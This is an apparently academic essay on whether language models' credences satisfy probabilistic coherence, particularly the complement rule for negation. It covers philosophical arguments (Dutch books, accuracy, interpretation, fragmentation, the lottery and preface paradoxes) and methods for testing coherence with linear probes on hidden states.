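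Conjunction closure can fail even when credences are coherent. In the Paris and Proust example, the credences were 0.80 in p, 0.70 in q and 0.55 in "p and q". With a threshold of 0.65, the model believes p and believes q but does not believe "p and q". The lottery and preface paradoxes rely on cases like this, and they make conjunction closure the most disputed of the five demands. A model that accepts two claims but rejects their conjunction may therefore still have coherent credences.

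The complement rule assumes that every proposition is either true or false. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes that assign probabilities to three options: true, false and neither. They count a statement as believed, disbelieved or suspended according to which option is most probable. Suppose a statement gets 0.5 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.3 for neither. In the three-valued logic they use, negation swaps true and false but leaves "neither" alone, so the negated statement should get 0.2 for true, 0.5 for false and 0.3 for neither. The two probabilities of "true" then sum to 0.7 rather than 1, even though the attitudes are consistent. A negation test for probes like these should check whether the probabilities of true and false swap.

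### Which checks follow from the axioms

The complement rule follows from the axioms in two steps. Since p and not-p are incompatible, the probability of "p or not-p" is P(p) + P(not-p). Since "p or not-p" is a logical truth, that probability is 1. Therefore

P(not-p) = 1 − P(p)

A similar argument applies whenever we split a proposition into parts that don't overlap. Either Proust was French or he wasn't, so p divides into "p and q" and "p and not-q":

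P(p) = P(p and q) + P(p and not-q)

With the credences above, 0.80 = 0.55 + 0.25. This partition check catches a failure that the complement rule misses. A readout that returns 0.5 for every sentence passes every negation test, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But it fails the partition check, because it gives p a credence of 0.5 while the credences of p's two parts sum to 1.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, built a set of linked questions on these principles. In some of their cases, a model has to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral, and the instructions state that exactly one of these three labels applies. For each label, the model gives the probability of the statement that the label applies, the statement that it does not apply, and the statement that one of the other two applies. It also chooses among all three labels directly. If the model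 gives entailment 0.5 and the other two labels 0.3 and 0.2, then it should give 0.5 to both "The label is not entailment" and "The label is either neutral or contradiction". The direct choice should give the same probabilities for the three labels.

None of these checks requires knowing which label is correct. Most of them assume that the model follows the instruction that exactly one label applies. If it treats a case as possibly fitting two labels, its three probabilities might sensibly sum to more than 1. Comparing "The label is entailment" with "The label is not entailment" is the cleanest check because it does not depend on that instruction.

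Conjunctions are harder to check, because credences in p and in q do not determine the credence in "p and q". They only put bounds on it:

max(0, P(p) + P(q) − 1) ≤ P(p and q) ≤ min(P(p), P(q))

If P(p) = 0.8 and P(q) = 0.7, then P(p and q) must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. It can't be above 0.7 because the conjunction is true only when q is true. It can't be below 0.5 because the conjunction is false only when p is false (probability 0.2) or q is false (probability 0.3), and the probability that at least one of them is false is at most 0.5.

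Both ends of this range are possible. Cell credences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 give the lower bound, and 0.7, 0.1, 0 and 0.2 give the upper bound. The product of 0.8 and 0.7, which is 0.56, is the right answer only if p and q are probabilistically independent. A researcher who penalized a model for answering 0.65 would be testing for independence, which coherence doesn't require.

The bounds are most useful for claims a model is confident about. If its credences in two claims are 0.99 and 0.98, its credence in the conjunction must be between 0.97 and 0.98. If both are 0.5, anything from 0 to 0.5 is allowed, so a model could answer almost arbitrarily without breaking a rule. Asking about more combinations makes the test stricter. If the model also gives a credence in "p and not-q" or "p or q", only one value is allowed for "p and q", since P(p and q) = P(p) + P(q) − P(p or q).

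A model can pass every check on pairs of claims and still be incoherent overall. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl each answer a yes-or-no question, and a model gives each of them a 0.5 chance of answering "yes". It is also certain, for each pair, that the two people answer differently. This is possible for any one pair but not for all three pairs at once, because with only two possible answers at least two people must agree. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) ranks such checks by how many claims each involves, with negation at the lowest level and conjunction at the next. Checking a whole set of claims for coherence is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the set grows. In practice, researchers can therefore show that a model is incoherent much more easily than they can show that a large set of its credences is coherent.

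### From sentences to propositions

An algebra contains propositions, but researchers can only give sentences to a model. Logicians connect the two by grouping sentences that are logically equivalent, meaning true in exactly the same cases. "Paris is in France", "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" and "Paris is in France, or Paris is in France and Proust was French" all belong to the same group. We can build infinitely many sentences from p and q, but they all fall into sixteen groups, one for each proposition in the table.

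Negation is still well defined after the grouping, because if two sentences are equivalent, so are their negations. *On the foundations of logic and probability, II. Modal probability spaces* (2026) attaches probabilities directly to these groups and proves the complement rule for them, which states that the probability of a group's complement is 1 minus the probability of the group.

For the same reason, a model that gives different credences to equivalent sentences creates a problem for the complement rule. Suppose a readout returns 0.95 for "Paris is in France", 0.85 for "France is the country Paris is in" and 0.10 for "Paris is not in France". The credences in the proposition and its negation add up to 1.05 with the first wording and 0.95 with the second. Neither total is the correct one, because the readout has not yielded a single credence in the proposition. A researcher who tried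 only one wording might report an excess or shortfall that is due more to the wording than to negation.

If a model's credences satisfy the complement rule for p and not-p, and for not-p and not-not-p, then its credence in not-not-p is 1 − (1 − P(p)), which equals P(p). So if its credences in p and not-not-p differ, they violate the rule for at least one of those pairs. Double negation can be easy to miss in ordinary questions. Li and colleagues note that "The label is not contradiction" is an example, since "contradiction" already means that something is false, and a model might interpret the sentence the opposite way. They therefore repeat their main comparison without such labels. They also ask "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead of "Is the label not X?", because people can hear the shorter question as a hint that the label is X.

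Logical equivalence doesn't cover every pair of sentences with the same meaning. No rule about "not", "and" and "or" shows that "Ana is taller than Ben" is equivalent to "Ben is shorter than Ana". To group such sentences together, a researcher has to consider what the words mean and judge which rewordings preserve the meaning.

Finding a sentence's true negation also takes some care. "Paris is in Spain" is incompatible with "Paris is in France", but both could be false, so credences in them only have to sum to 1 or less. Adding "not" to a sentence doesn't always produce its negation either. In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) found test data that treated pairs like "A man is smoking" and "A man is not smoking" as contradictory. Both are true if one man is smoking and another isn't, so a model could coherently have a credence of 0.9 in each.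 Asher and Bhar repaired such pairs with sentences like "No man is smoking".

### Why next-token probabilities do not settle the matter

A language model's next-token probabilities always sum to 1, but this makes its credences coherent only as probabilities of strings. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of symbols. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of each symbol given the ones before it, times the probability that the string ends there. This distribution obeys all the probability axioms. Negation in it means taking the complement, so the negation of "The next token is 'True'" is "The next token is something else".

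The complement rule for propositions is about something different. Suppose a researcher gives a model two prompts, each ending with "True or false?":

| Statement in the prompt | P("True") | P("False") | P(any other token) | Credence: "True" as a share of "True" and "False" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Paris is not in France. | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

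Each row of token probabilities sums to 1 because of the formula that turns logits into probabilities. Within each prompt, the shares of "True" and "False" also sum to 1 because the researcher divided by their total. The complement rule requires the credences from the two rows to sum to 1, but here they sum to 1.2. The model computes each row separately, and the formula does not make the credences satisfy the rule. If they do satisfy it, that is because of what the model learned.

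The probability that a model will produce a sentence is an even worse guide to its credence. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives the example of two strings that describe the same event, "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents". *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) suggests splitting a string's probability into the probability of its meaning and the probability of expressing that meaning in those words. On that view, a true sentence can be improbable just because few people would phrase it that way.

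String probabilities and credences sometimes have to be ordered in opposite ways. Any text that begins "Paris is in France or Proust was French" also begins "Paris is in France", so the longer opening cannot be more probable than the shorter one. But the proposition that Paris is in France or Proust was French is at least as probable as the proposition that Paris is in France.

Asher and Bhar argue that language models cannot handle negation properly because they assign probabilities to strings rather than propositions. Any distribution over propositions gives p and not-p probabilities that sum to 1. In a distribution over individual strings, the sentences for p and not-p share a total probability of 1 with every other string, so their probabilities sum to less than 1 if any other string has nonzero probability. Similarly, every logical truth should have probability 1, but two different strings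 cannot both have it. Asher and Bhar say that a model with such probabilities "strongly hallucinates", because its probabilities would be wrong whatever the world was like.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that the probability of producing a sentence is not a credence in what the sentence says. If someone asks Ana to say something about Paris, the chance that she replies "Paris is in France" may be one in a thousand, though she has no doubt that it is. Asher and Bhar recognize that their proof does not apply when a model has to choose between two answers, exactly one of which must be true. They trained several models to answer questions such as "Was there a red car?" after reading either "There was a red car" or "There was no red car". The two larger models answered every question correctly. Their architecture guaranteed only that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would sum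 to 1 for each question, so the models had to learn from training that "no" in the text reverses the answer.

Without such training, models often ignored negation. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that fills in missing words, completed "A teacher is most likely teaching at a ___" and "A teacher is not most likely teaching at a ___" in similar ways. In one set of 51 such pairs, it chose the same word for both sentences in 32. Asher and Bhar's remedy treats negation as an operation on the model's output. It takes the five likeliest words for the positive sentence and replaces each probability x with 1 − x for the negative one. After that, the two sentences never received the same word, which the calculation guarantees by ranking the positive sentence's likeliest word last. The new numbers also sum to at least 4, so they cannot be probabilities of competing words for the blank. They make more sense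 as five separate credences in sentences such as "The teacher is not teaching at a school". Because the method imposes the complement rule on the output, its success is no evidence that the model already had coherent credences.

Predicting text perfectly would not guarantee coherence either. Dragonevskiy imagines training data written in equal parts by two people. One always asserts a claim and writes formally 80% of the time, while the other always denies it and writes informally 80% of the time. The best possible predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal prompt and 0.2 after an informal one. The probabilities of the claim and its negation therefore sum to 1 if a researcher asks about both in the same style, but to 1.6 if she asks about the claim formally and its negation informally.

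One could reply that the predictor is not being irrational, because style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but points out that a user's style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. A negation test therefore has to change only the negation, and a separate test has to check whether the credence stays the same when the wording changes.

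## Must a believer's attitudes respect an algebra of propositions?

If a model's credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1.2, they break the complement rule. Whether this is evidence that the model has no credences at all depends on what kind of rule it is. Some philosophers treat coherence as an ideal, so someone can fall short of it and still be a believer. Others think a system without a fair amount of coherence has no beliefs.

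### The sure-loss argument

In "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey remarked in passing that a bookmaker could exploit anyone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in 1937. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money whatever happens a Dutch book.

The argument links credences to prices. If Ana's credence in p is 0.9, then a ticket that pays $1 if p is true, and nothing otherwise, is worth 90 cents to her. If her credence in not-p is 0.3, a similar ticket on not-p is worth 30 cents to her, so she is willing to pay $1.20 for the two. Exactly one of them will pay out, so she gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whether or not p is true. If her credences added up to less than 1, say 0.6 and 0.2, a bookmaker would buy the tickets from her instead. She would accept 80 cents for the pair and then owe $1.

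De Finetti called credences that allow such a loss "incoherent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the two theorems behind the argument. If someone's prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees them a loss. If the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets does. The second theorem matters because obeying the axioms would be no protection if a bookmaker could still guarantee the person a loss.

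Ana could refuse to bet. She could also be lucky, because a bookmaker who bought the two tickets from her for $1.20 would give her a sure gain of 20 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that this seems to be an equally good argument for being incoherent. He solves the problem by assuming that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as exactly fair ones. Someone with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 will then buy the two tickets for 86 and 9 cents, which guarantees a gain of 5 cents. Coherent people can therefore have sure gains too, and they never accept a sure loss.

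Another objection is that losing money is a practical problem, which has nothing to do with whether Ana's beliefs are true. The philosopher Brian Skyrms replied that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency. Two tickets that together always pay $1 are worth $1, but Ana values them at $1.20 when someone describes them separately. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, accepts this reading but thinks it shows an inconsistency in Ana's preferences, which still doesn't explain what is wrong with her beliefs. The objection is stronger for a language model, which has no money to lose, although researchers can calculate how much someone would lose by betting on its probabilities.

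### The accuracy argument

Joyce's own argument concerns truth rather than money. He begins by distinguishing guesses from estimates. If you guess how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten attempts, you are either right or wrong, however close you come. An estimate is better the closer it comes, and 3.27 can be a good estimate even though a player can't get 3.27 hits. Joyce compares full beliefs to guesses and credences to estimates. A credence in p estimates p's truth value, which is 1 if p is true and 0 if it is false.

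One way to measure inaccuracy is to square the distance between each credence and the truth value, then add up the results. Ana's credences of 0.9 and 0.3 do worse on this measure than 0.8 and 0.2, whichever claim is true:

| Credences in p and not-p | Inaccuracy if p is true | Inaccuracy if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

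So Ana can see, without knowing anything about p, that other credences would be more accurate. In general, someone with credence x in p and y in not-p can find more accurate credences by replacing x with (x + 1 − y) / 2 and y with 1 minus that number. To see why this works, plot each pair of credences as a point, with the credence in p on one axis and the credence in not-p on the other. The perfectly accurate pair is (1, 0) if p is true and (0, 1) if p is false, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between these two points. The formula moves any point off the line to the nearest point on it, which is closer to both ends. From a point on the line, you can only get closer to one end by moving away from the other.

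Joyce proves a similar result for violations of any axiom, and for every measure of inaccuracy that meets certain conditions. He compares the credences case by case because an average over the cases would need probabilities as weights, and incoherent credences don't supply one consistent set.

The conditions on the measure are controversial. Maher argues in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of them are implausible and that the proof fails without them. Dethier (2022) argues that considerations of truth alone cannot support the conclusion. *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* grants that the argument works if credences are the only belief-like attitudes, but finds a gap in it if people also have full beliefs. For example, the more accurate credences might come with less accurate full beliefs.

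The argument also indicates how much a violation matters. With the squared measure, the avoidable inaccuracy is half the square of the amount by which the sum misses 1. Ana's sum is 0.2 too high, so her avoidable inaccuracy is 0.02. If her sum were only 0.02 too high, it would be 0.0002, so on this measure slight incoherence hardly reduces a believer's accuracy.

A similar argument applies to full belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* shows that suspending judgement on two contradictory claims is always better than believing both. Suppose a true belief scores 1, a false belief scores −2, and suspending judgement scores 0. Believing both p and not-p then scores −1, because one belief is true and the other false. The argument depends on a false belief being worse than a true one is good. If they counted equally, believing both would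 score 0, the same as suspending judgement.

### What the two arguments assume

Neither argument shows that a person who has a credence in p must also have one in not-p, because both show only what is wrong with a pair of credences that someone already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) assumes that the propositions someone has an opinion about form an algebra. Joyce assumes this too, and also that his subject has a precise credence in every proposition in the algebra. He calls this second assumption "absurd" as a description of real people, who need not have a definite degree of belief in many propositions, and treats it as a useful fiction.

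For negation, though, the betting picture suggests that coverage requires little beyond an attitude to p. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.9 in p and is as willing to sell a ticket on p for 90 cents as to buy one. If she sells it, she loses 10 cents if p is true and gains 90 cents if p is false. She would get the same results by buying a ticket on not-p for 10 cents. So anyone whose attitude to p fixes both a buying and a selling price already has, in effect, a price for not-p. Ana might not recognise that the two bets are equivalent, and so might pay 30 cents for the ticket on not-p. The argument doesn't extend to conjunctions, because her prices for p and for q don't determine what she would pay for a ticket on "p and q".

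### Coherence as a condition of interpretation

Davidson and Lewis make coherence a precondition of belief because an interpreter must assume it to work out what a speaker means. An interpreter who hears a stranger utter the same sentence whenever it rains might guess that it means "It is raining". Her guess makes sense only if he generally believes what is obvious and doesn't also believe the opposite. If he were just as likely to believe that it was dry, or to believe both, his words would give her no reason to prefer one translation to another. Davidson concluded that isolated "beliefs" that don't cohere with each other would not really be beliefs.

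W. V. Quine suggested that an interpreter can recognise a foreign word for "not" by its effect, since adding it to a short sentence turns a speaker's assent into dissent, and dissent into assent. If a speaker assents to a sentence both with and without the supposed "not", the interpreter has probably mistranslated the word. Similarly, the imagined model that output "Yes" to both questions about Canberra may have failed to process "false", rather than having contradictory beliefs. If so, its second answer isn't evidence about its attitude to the negation.

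A representationalist could reply that the need for coherence limits only what interpreters can find out. Someone might have many conflicting beliefs that nobody could identify from outside. Interpretationists deny this, because they hold that a person's beliefs are just the ones a fully informed interpreter would attribute. Even if they are right, the argument supports only rough coherence, since an interpreter could easily make sense of someone whose credences in p and not-p summed to 1.02.

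Herrmann and Levinstein draw on this tradition in giving three reasons for their own coherence standard:

- Decision theory, formal epistemology and theories of interpretation typically define credences over an algebra and require them to obey the axioms. If a model's beliefs are supposed to explain its success, they should at least approximate the best account of rational belief.
- A method of measuring beliefs should give the same result when it measures the same attitude in slightly different ways. Swapping the two halves of a conjunction, for example, shouldn't change the result. A researcher should also be able to infer from a strong belief that Paris is in France that the model strongly disbelieves the negation.
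- Coherence lets us understand the model as having roughly one view of the world. If a readout gave very different results for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", it would be hard to say what the model believed.

The appeal to theory is the least persuasive of these, because the theories mostly assume an algebra instead of arguing for one. The point about measurement is hard to deny, but it applies more to the measuring method than to the believer. A probe that gives high values to both p and not-p may be a bad probe for a coherent model. The demand for a single view does concern the believer, although some philosophers doubt that even people have a single view.

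### People, and the limits of logic

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that people are not perfectly coherent either, citing the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In an experiment they published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman had participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who was concerned about discrimination and social justice. Most participants judged her more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That judgment is incoherent because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

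People seem to do better with negation. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that the probabilities people gave to a claim and its complement generally summed to about 1. But when the researchers split one side into several more specific possibilities, the probabilities of the parts summed to more than the probability people had given the whole. A negation test can therefore make someone look more coherent than she is.

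The usual reply is that the axioms describe an ideal. People who got the Linda question wrong still have beliefs about her, and in Hofweber and colleagues' terms they are irrational, not arational. Moss (2019), in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, notes that people are generally moved to remove inconsistencies they discover in their beliefs. A disposition to correct contradictions may therefore matter more to being a believer than never having any. The reply also applies to models, since errors too small to disqualify people as believers shouldn't disqualify a model either.

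Even a careful person can't avoid some violations. The axioms require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, so anyone who obeys them is logically omniscient. Suppose someone shows Ana a page-long formula built from "and", "or" and "not" that is a logical truth. She can't work this out in the time she has, and a credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than certainty. But if she sells a ticket that pays $1 if the formula is true for 50 cents, she is sure to lose 50 cents.

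Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a more realistic theory should replace what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. Ana would then have to be certain only of the logical truths she knows. She could keep her credence of 0.5, but the rules for credences would no longer be the same for everyone.

*Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* takes a related worry further. A sure loss is one that happens in every possible state, so what counts as a sure loss depends on which states there are. For example, George Orwell's real name was Eric Blair. On a standard view of names, there is no possible world in which Orwell exists but isn't Blair, so anyone less than certain that Orwell is Blair faces a sure loss. The loss is no longer guaranteed if the names can stand for different people, as logicians allow when they define logical truth. The paper finds problems with combining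 the interpretations, with accepting all of them and with choosing one, and concludes that the theorems can't justify any principle of rationality.

These problems hardly affect the complement rule. Ana can give 0.5 to the difficult formula and 0.5 to its negation without knowing whether the formula is true. She only has to notice that the second sentence is the first with "It is not the case that" in front. Someone who has never heard of Eric Blair can likewise give "Orwell is Blair" a credence of 0.1 and its negation 0.9. It is much harder to give all logically equivalent sentences the same credence, because two sentences can be equivalent without anyone having noticed.

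### Divided minds

People also have contradictory beliefs because they don't consider all their beliefs together. Lewis wrote that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs on different occasions and didn't notice that they couldn't all be true.

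The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts two models of how minds store beliefs. In the first, all of a person's beliefs form one connected web, so changing any of them can affect the rest. In the second, beliefs are stored in separate fragments, and updating a belief in one fragment needn't change related beliefs elsewhere. Different fragments might even hold copies of the same belief.

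Robert Stalnaker used the idea of fragments to explain why people don't believe everything that follows from what they believe. Each fragment can be coherent even if the whole mind isn't. If Ana believes p in one fragment and q in another, she may not believe "p and q" in any fragment. Andy Egan has argued that fragmentation can be useful, because if perception sometimes produces false beliefs automatically, keeping them apart from other beliefs limits the damage they do.

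Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek instead treat beliefs as relative to questions. A question divides the possible situations by which answer is true in them, and a person has beliefs relative to the questions whose answers she can distinguish. Stalnaker's example of William III of England shows why this is attractive. In 1700 the king might have believed that England could avoid a war with France. Avoiding a war entails avoiding a nuclear war, but it would be odd to say that he believed England could avoid a nuclear war, since he had never had any reason to ask about one.

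Closure under negation fits these views well. The answers to a question generate an algebra, and p and not-p both answer the question whether p. William III had no attitude to the claim that England could avoid a nuclear war or to its negation. But someone with attitudes to p and to q may have none to their conjunction, because p and q may answer different questions that the person never considers together.

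Fragmentation could explain why a language model gives one answer to a question in a history quiz and a conflicting answer in a travel conversation. But without independent evidence of where the boundaries between fragments are, a researcher could explain away any contradiction by assigning the two answers to different fragments. For example, correcting the model's quiz answer might change its answers to related history questions but not to travel questions, which would be evidence of a boundary. Fragmentation is a much less plausible explanation if a model accepts both p and not-p when the surrounding text is the same.

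### Believers without a concept of negation

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak, although the dog presumably has no word or general concept for "not".

Davidson disagreed. He doubted that the dog has the other beliefs about trees and cats that would give this belief its content. He also thought that a believer must understand that beliefs can be mistaken, and that this understanding requires language. Most accounts of belief are less demanding. As the Open Encyclopedia notes, an animal could have the dispositions that go with a belief, or represent something in an internal code, without speaking a natural language.

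José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking without Words*, explains how an animal might manage without real negation. It could represent pairs of contraries, such as present and absent or safe and dangerous. An animal that represents a predator as absent is using a predicate that excludes "present", rather than applying "not" to the thought that the predator is present. Contraries are enough for some simple reasoning, but they don't generate an algebra. The animal could have the thought that the cat is absent and the thought that the food is present without being able to deny their conjunction. On Bermúdez's view, negating any thought requires thinking about thoughts, which requires language.

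If he is right, a believer need not have an attitude to the negation of every proposition it has an attitude to, but it still needs something that partly serves the same function. A dog that barked up the oak and also behaved in every way as if the oak were empty would not believe that the cat was there. The lack of attitudes to negations is harder to excuse in language models than in animals, because the models are trained on text full of the word "not" and use it constantly.

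Gareth Evans proposed a different test of whether someone has thoughts, which he called the generality constraint. It requires thoughts to have parts that the thinker can recombine. If Ana can think that Ben is tall and that Carl is hungry, she must also be able to think that Ben is hungry and that Carl is tall.

Neither Evans's constraint nor closure under logical operations implies the other. "Ben is tall" and "Carl is hungry" generate an algebra of sixteen propositions, and "Ben is hungry" is not one of them. Conversely, a creature could recombine names and predicates freely without having a concept of negation. The constraint also concerns what someone can think, whereas coverage requires her to have an attitude. Ana might understand "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" without having a credence in it.

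### The lottery and the preface

Moss observes that people are rarely if ever certain of anything, so they would have few beliefs if belief required certainty. But if a high credence short of certainty is enough, someone can fully believe each of two propositions without fully believing their conjunction.

Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Ana's credence that any particular ticket will lose is 0.999. If belief is a credence above 0.99, she believes of each ticket that it will lose. She also believes that one ticket will win. These 1,001 beliefs can't all be true. Ana's credence in the conjunction "Ticket 1 will lose, and ticket 2 will lose, and so on" for all 1,000 tickets is 0, even though her credences obey every axiom of probability.

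In David Makinson's preface paradox (1965), an author has checked and believes each of the 300 claims in her book. She writes in the preface that the book surely contains some mistakes, as most books do. If her credence in each claim is 0.99 and she treats the mistakes as independent, her credence that the book contains none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. She therefore believes every claim in the book but disbelieves their conjunction, which seems reasonable.

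One response is to define full belief as a credence of 1. That restores closure under conjunction, because if p and q each have a credence of 1, so does "p and q". But then the author believes almost nothing in her own book. Another response is to deny that Ana believes her ticket will lose, and say she only thinks it very unlikely to win. This is more plausible for the lottery than for the preface, because authors do seem to believe what they write.

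Neither paradox produces a contradictory pair. Ana believes that ticket 1 will lose and disbelieves that it will win, and the author is equally consistent about each of her claims. The inconsistency appears only when many beliefs are combined. A researcher can therefore test a model for contradictory pairs without taking a side on the paradoxes, but would be taking a side by penalizing the model for rejecting a long conjunction of claims it accepts individually.

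### Negation without precise credences

Some attitudes break the usual complement rule but follow a negation rule of their own. Suppose Ana has heard conflicting reports about the pharmacy, and no single number captures how confident she is that it is open (p). Formal epistemologists can represent her state with a set of credence functions instead of one. If the credences those functions assign to p range from 0.6 to 0.9, her lower credence in p is 0.6 and her upper credence is 0.9.

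Each function in the set obeys the complement rule, so the one that gives p the lowest value must give not-p the highest. In general,

lower credence in p = 1 − upper credence in not-p

Ana's credence in not-p therefore runs from 0.1 to 0.4. Her two lower credences sum to 0.7 and her two upper credences to 1.3, yet she is coherent. On one interpretation, the lower credence is the most she would pay for a ticket and the upper credence is the least she would sell it for. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket on p and 10 cents for one on not-p, so a bookmaker who sold her both would lose 30 cents. The sure-loss argument depends on the assumption that she has a single fair price for each ticket, at which she would either buy or sell.

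The rule also changes if some claims are neither true nor false, as the probes of Dies and colleagues allow. "Ben is tall" might be like this if Ben is a borderline case. Since negation only swaps true and false,

credence that p is true + credence that not-p is true = 1 − credence in "neither"

If Ana's credence in "neither" is 0.4, her credences in the other two options should sum to 0.6. Someone who applied the ordinary complement rule would report a shortfall of 0.4 even though her credences were coherent.

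A third truth value can explain credences in p and not-p that sum to less than 1, but not more, because a credence in "neither" can't be negative. Credences of 0.9 in p and 0.3 in not-p would still be incoherent, unless they were upper credences and the lower ones were 0.7 and 0.1. A researcher who offers that explanation has to find the lower credences too, since calling every excess an upper value would make the test impossible to fail.

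### Which demands are conditions of belief?

Believing that the pharmacy is open partly involves ruling out that it is closed. Belief therefore plausibly requires some sensitivity to negation, even in creatures that can represent only contraries, such as open and closed. For a believer that uses "not", this requirement extends to ordinary negated sentences. If it has an attitude to a sentence, it should usually have one to the sentence's negation too, and it should not regularly accept both in the same setting. A believer can meet this requirement even if separate fragments of its beliefs contradict each other and some sentences are too complicated for it to understand.

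It is plausible that a believer must satisfy the complement rule, but only approximately. Exact agreement is an ideal, and none of the arguments establishes how far a believer can fall short of it. An average deviation of 0.02 would be compatible with any of the accounts. But if we couldn't predict anything about a model's credences in the negations of simple claims from its credences in the claims themselves, even a philosopher who doesn't require believers to be very rational would have little reason to call them credences.

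It also seems that a believer must treat obvious rewordings alike, since otherwise the attitude would be to the sentence and not to what it expresses. Treating all logically equivalent sentences alike is an ideal that no finite thinker could reach. Having an attitude to every conjunction is also unrealistic, though a believer who could never combine two simple claims could not reason from them. The preface paradox gives a good reason to doubt that even an ideal believer would believe the conjunction of everything it believes.

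## How can the negation test be run on a model's hidden states?

If a believer has to satisfy the complement rule at least roughly, a researcher can use a language model's hidden states to test whether the model satisfies it. She gives the model a statement and its negation, saves a hidden state for each, and uses a probe to turn the two hidden states into credences. Then she checks whether the credences sum to about 1. Building a probe whose numbers are informative about the model is much harder than checking the sum.

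### From statements to credences

The researcher starts with statements she knows to be true or false, about facts the model has probably learned. Levinstein and Herrmann used Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's collection of 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. About half are true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the rest are false, such as "Alan Turing invented the power loom". Hardly any contained a negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote negated versions, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

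The researcher needs to negate false statements as well as true ones, because if every sentence with "not" were false, a probe could do well just by detecting the word. The researcher also needs compound sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, joined statements about cities with the words "It is the case both that", which makes the conjunction explicit.

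She then runs each sentence through the model separately and saves the hidden state at one token and one layer. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the tokens at the end can carry information about the whole sentence. Poulis and colleagues used the final full stop. Levinstein and Herrmann used the word before it, after finding in initial tests that the choice made little difference. They saved hidden states from three late layers of a 60-layer model, because a model presumably has to process a sentence's meaning before it can evaluate whether the sentence is true.

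Poulis and colleagues examined every layer of four models and found that the layer that best separates true from false statements depends on the task. They also found that asking the model to assess correctness changes the direction a probe learns, so a statement and its negation need the same surrounding text. With dozens of layers, a researcher may well find one where the credences for a statement and its negation happen to sum to 1. She should therefore choose the layer using other data, before she looks at any negation results.

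The usual probe is linear with a logistic output. It has one weight for each number in the hidden state, which means 4,096 weights for Llama 3.1 8B. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. This gives a score, or logit:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state and w is the list of weights. The probe converts the score into a credence with the logistic function:

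σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 gives a credence of 0.5, a large positive score gives one near 1, and a large negative score gives one near 0. Training adjusts w and b so that credences are near 1 for statements labelled true and near 0 for those labelled false. If this works, w is a candidate truth direction. The hidden states with a score of 0 form a flat surface, called the decision boundary, between those the probe classifies as true and those it classifies as false.

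Next, the researcher calibrates the probe on statements it did not train on. If only 70% of the statements with a credence of about 0.9 are true, she can make the probe less confident by multiplying every score by a number between 0 and 1. This improves the probe's forecasts, but they may still not be the model's credences. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. She can forecast prices very well by reversing the tips, but her forecasts are not what her uncle believes.

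Finally, she tests the probe on material that differs from its training data. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth. She can also hold out a logical form. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes probes trained on simple statements and tested on conjunctions and disjunctions of the same statements, so that missing facts cannot explain a failure. Holding out a form matters because probes that do well on new topics have often done badly on negated sentences.

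*Probing the Geometry of Truth* measures success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe can rank statements perfectly and still have incoherent credences. For example, if it gave every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.6, its AUROC would be 1, but its credences in each statement and its negation would sum to 1.5 instead of 1.

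### When do a probe's two credences sum to 1?

A probe returns a number for any hidden state, so it trivially satisfies closure under negation. The informative test is whether the probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation sum to one, as the complement rule requires.

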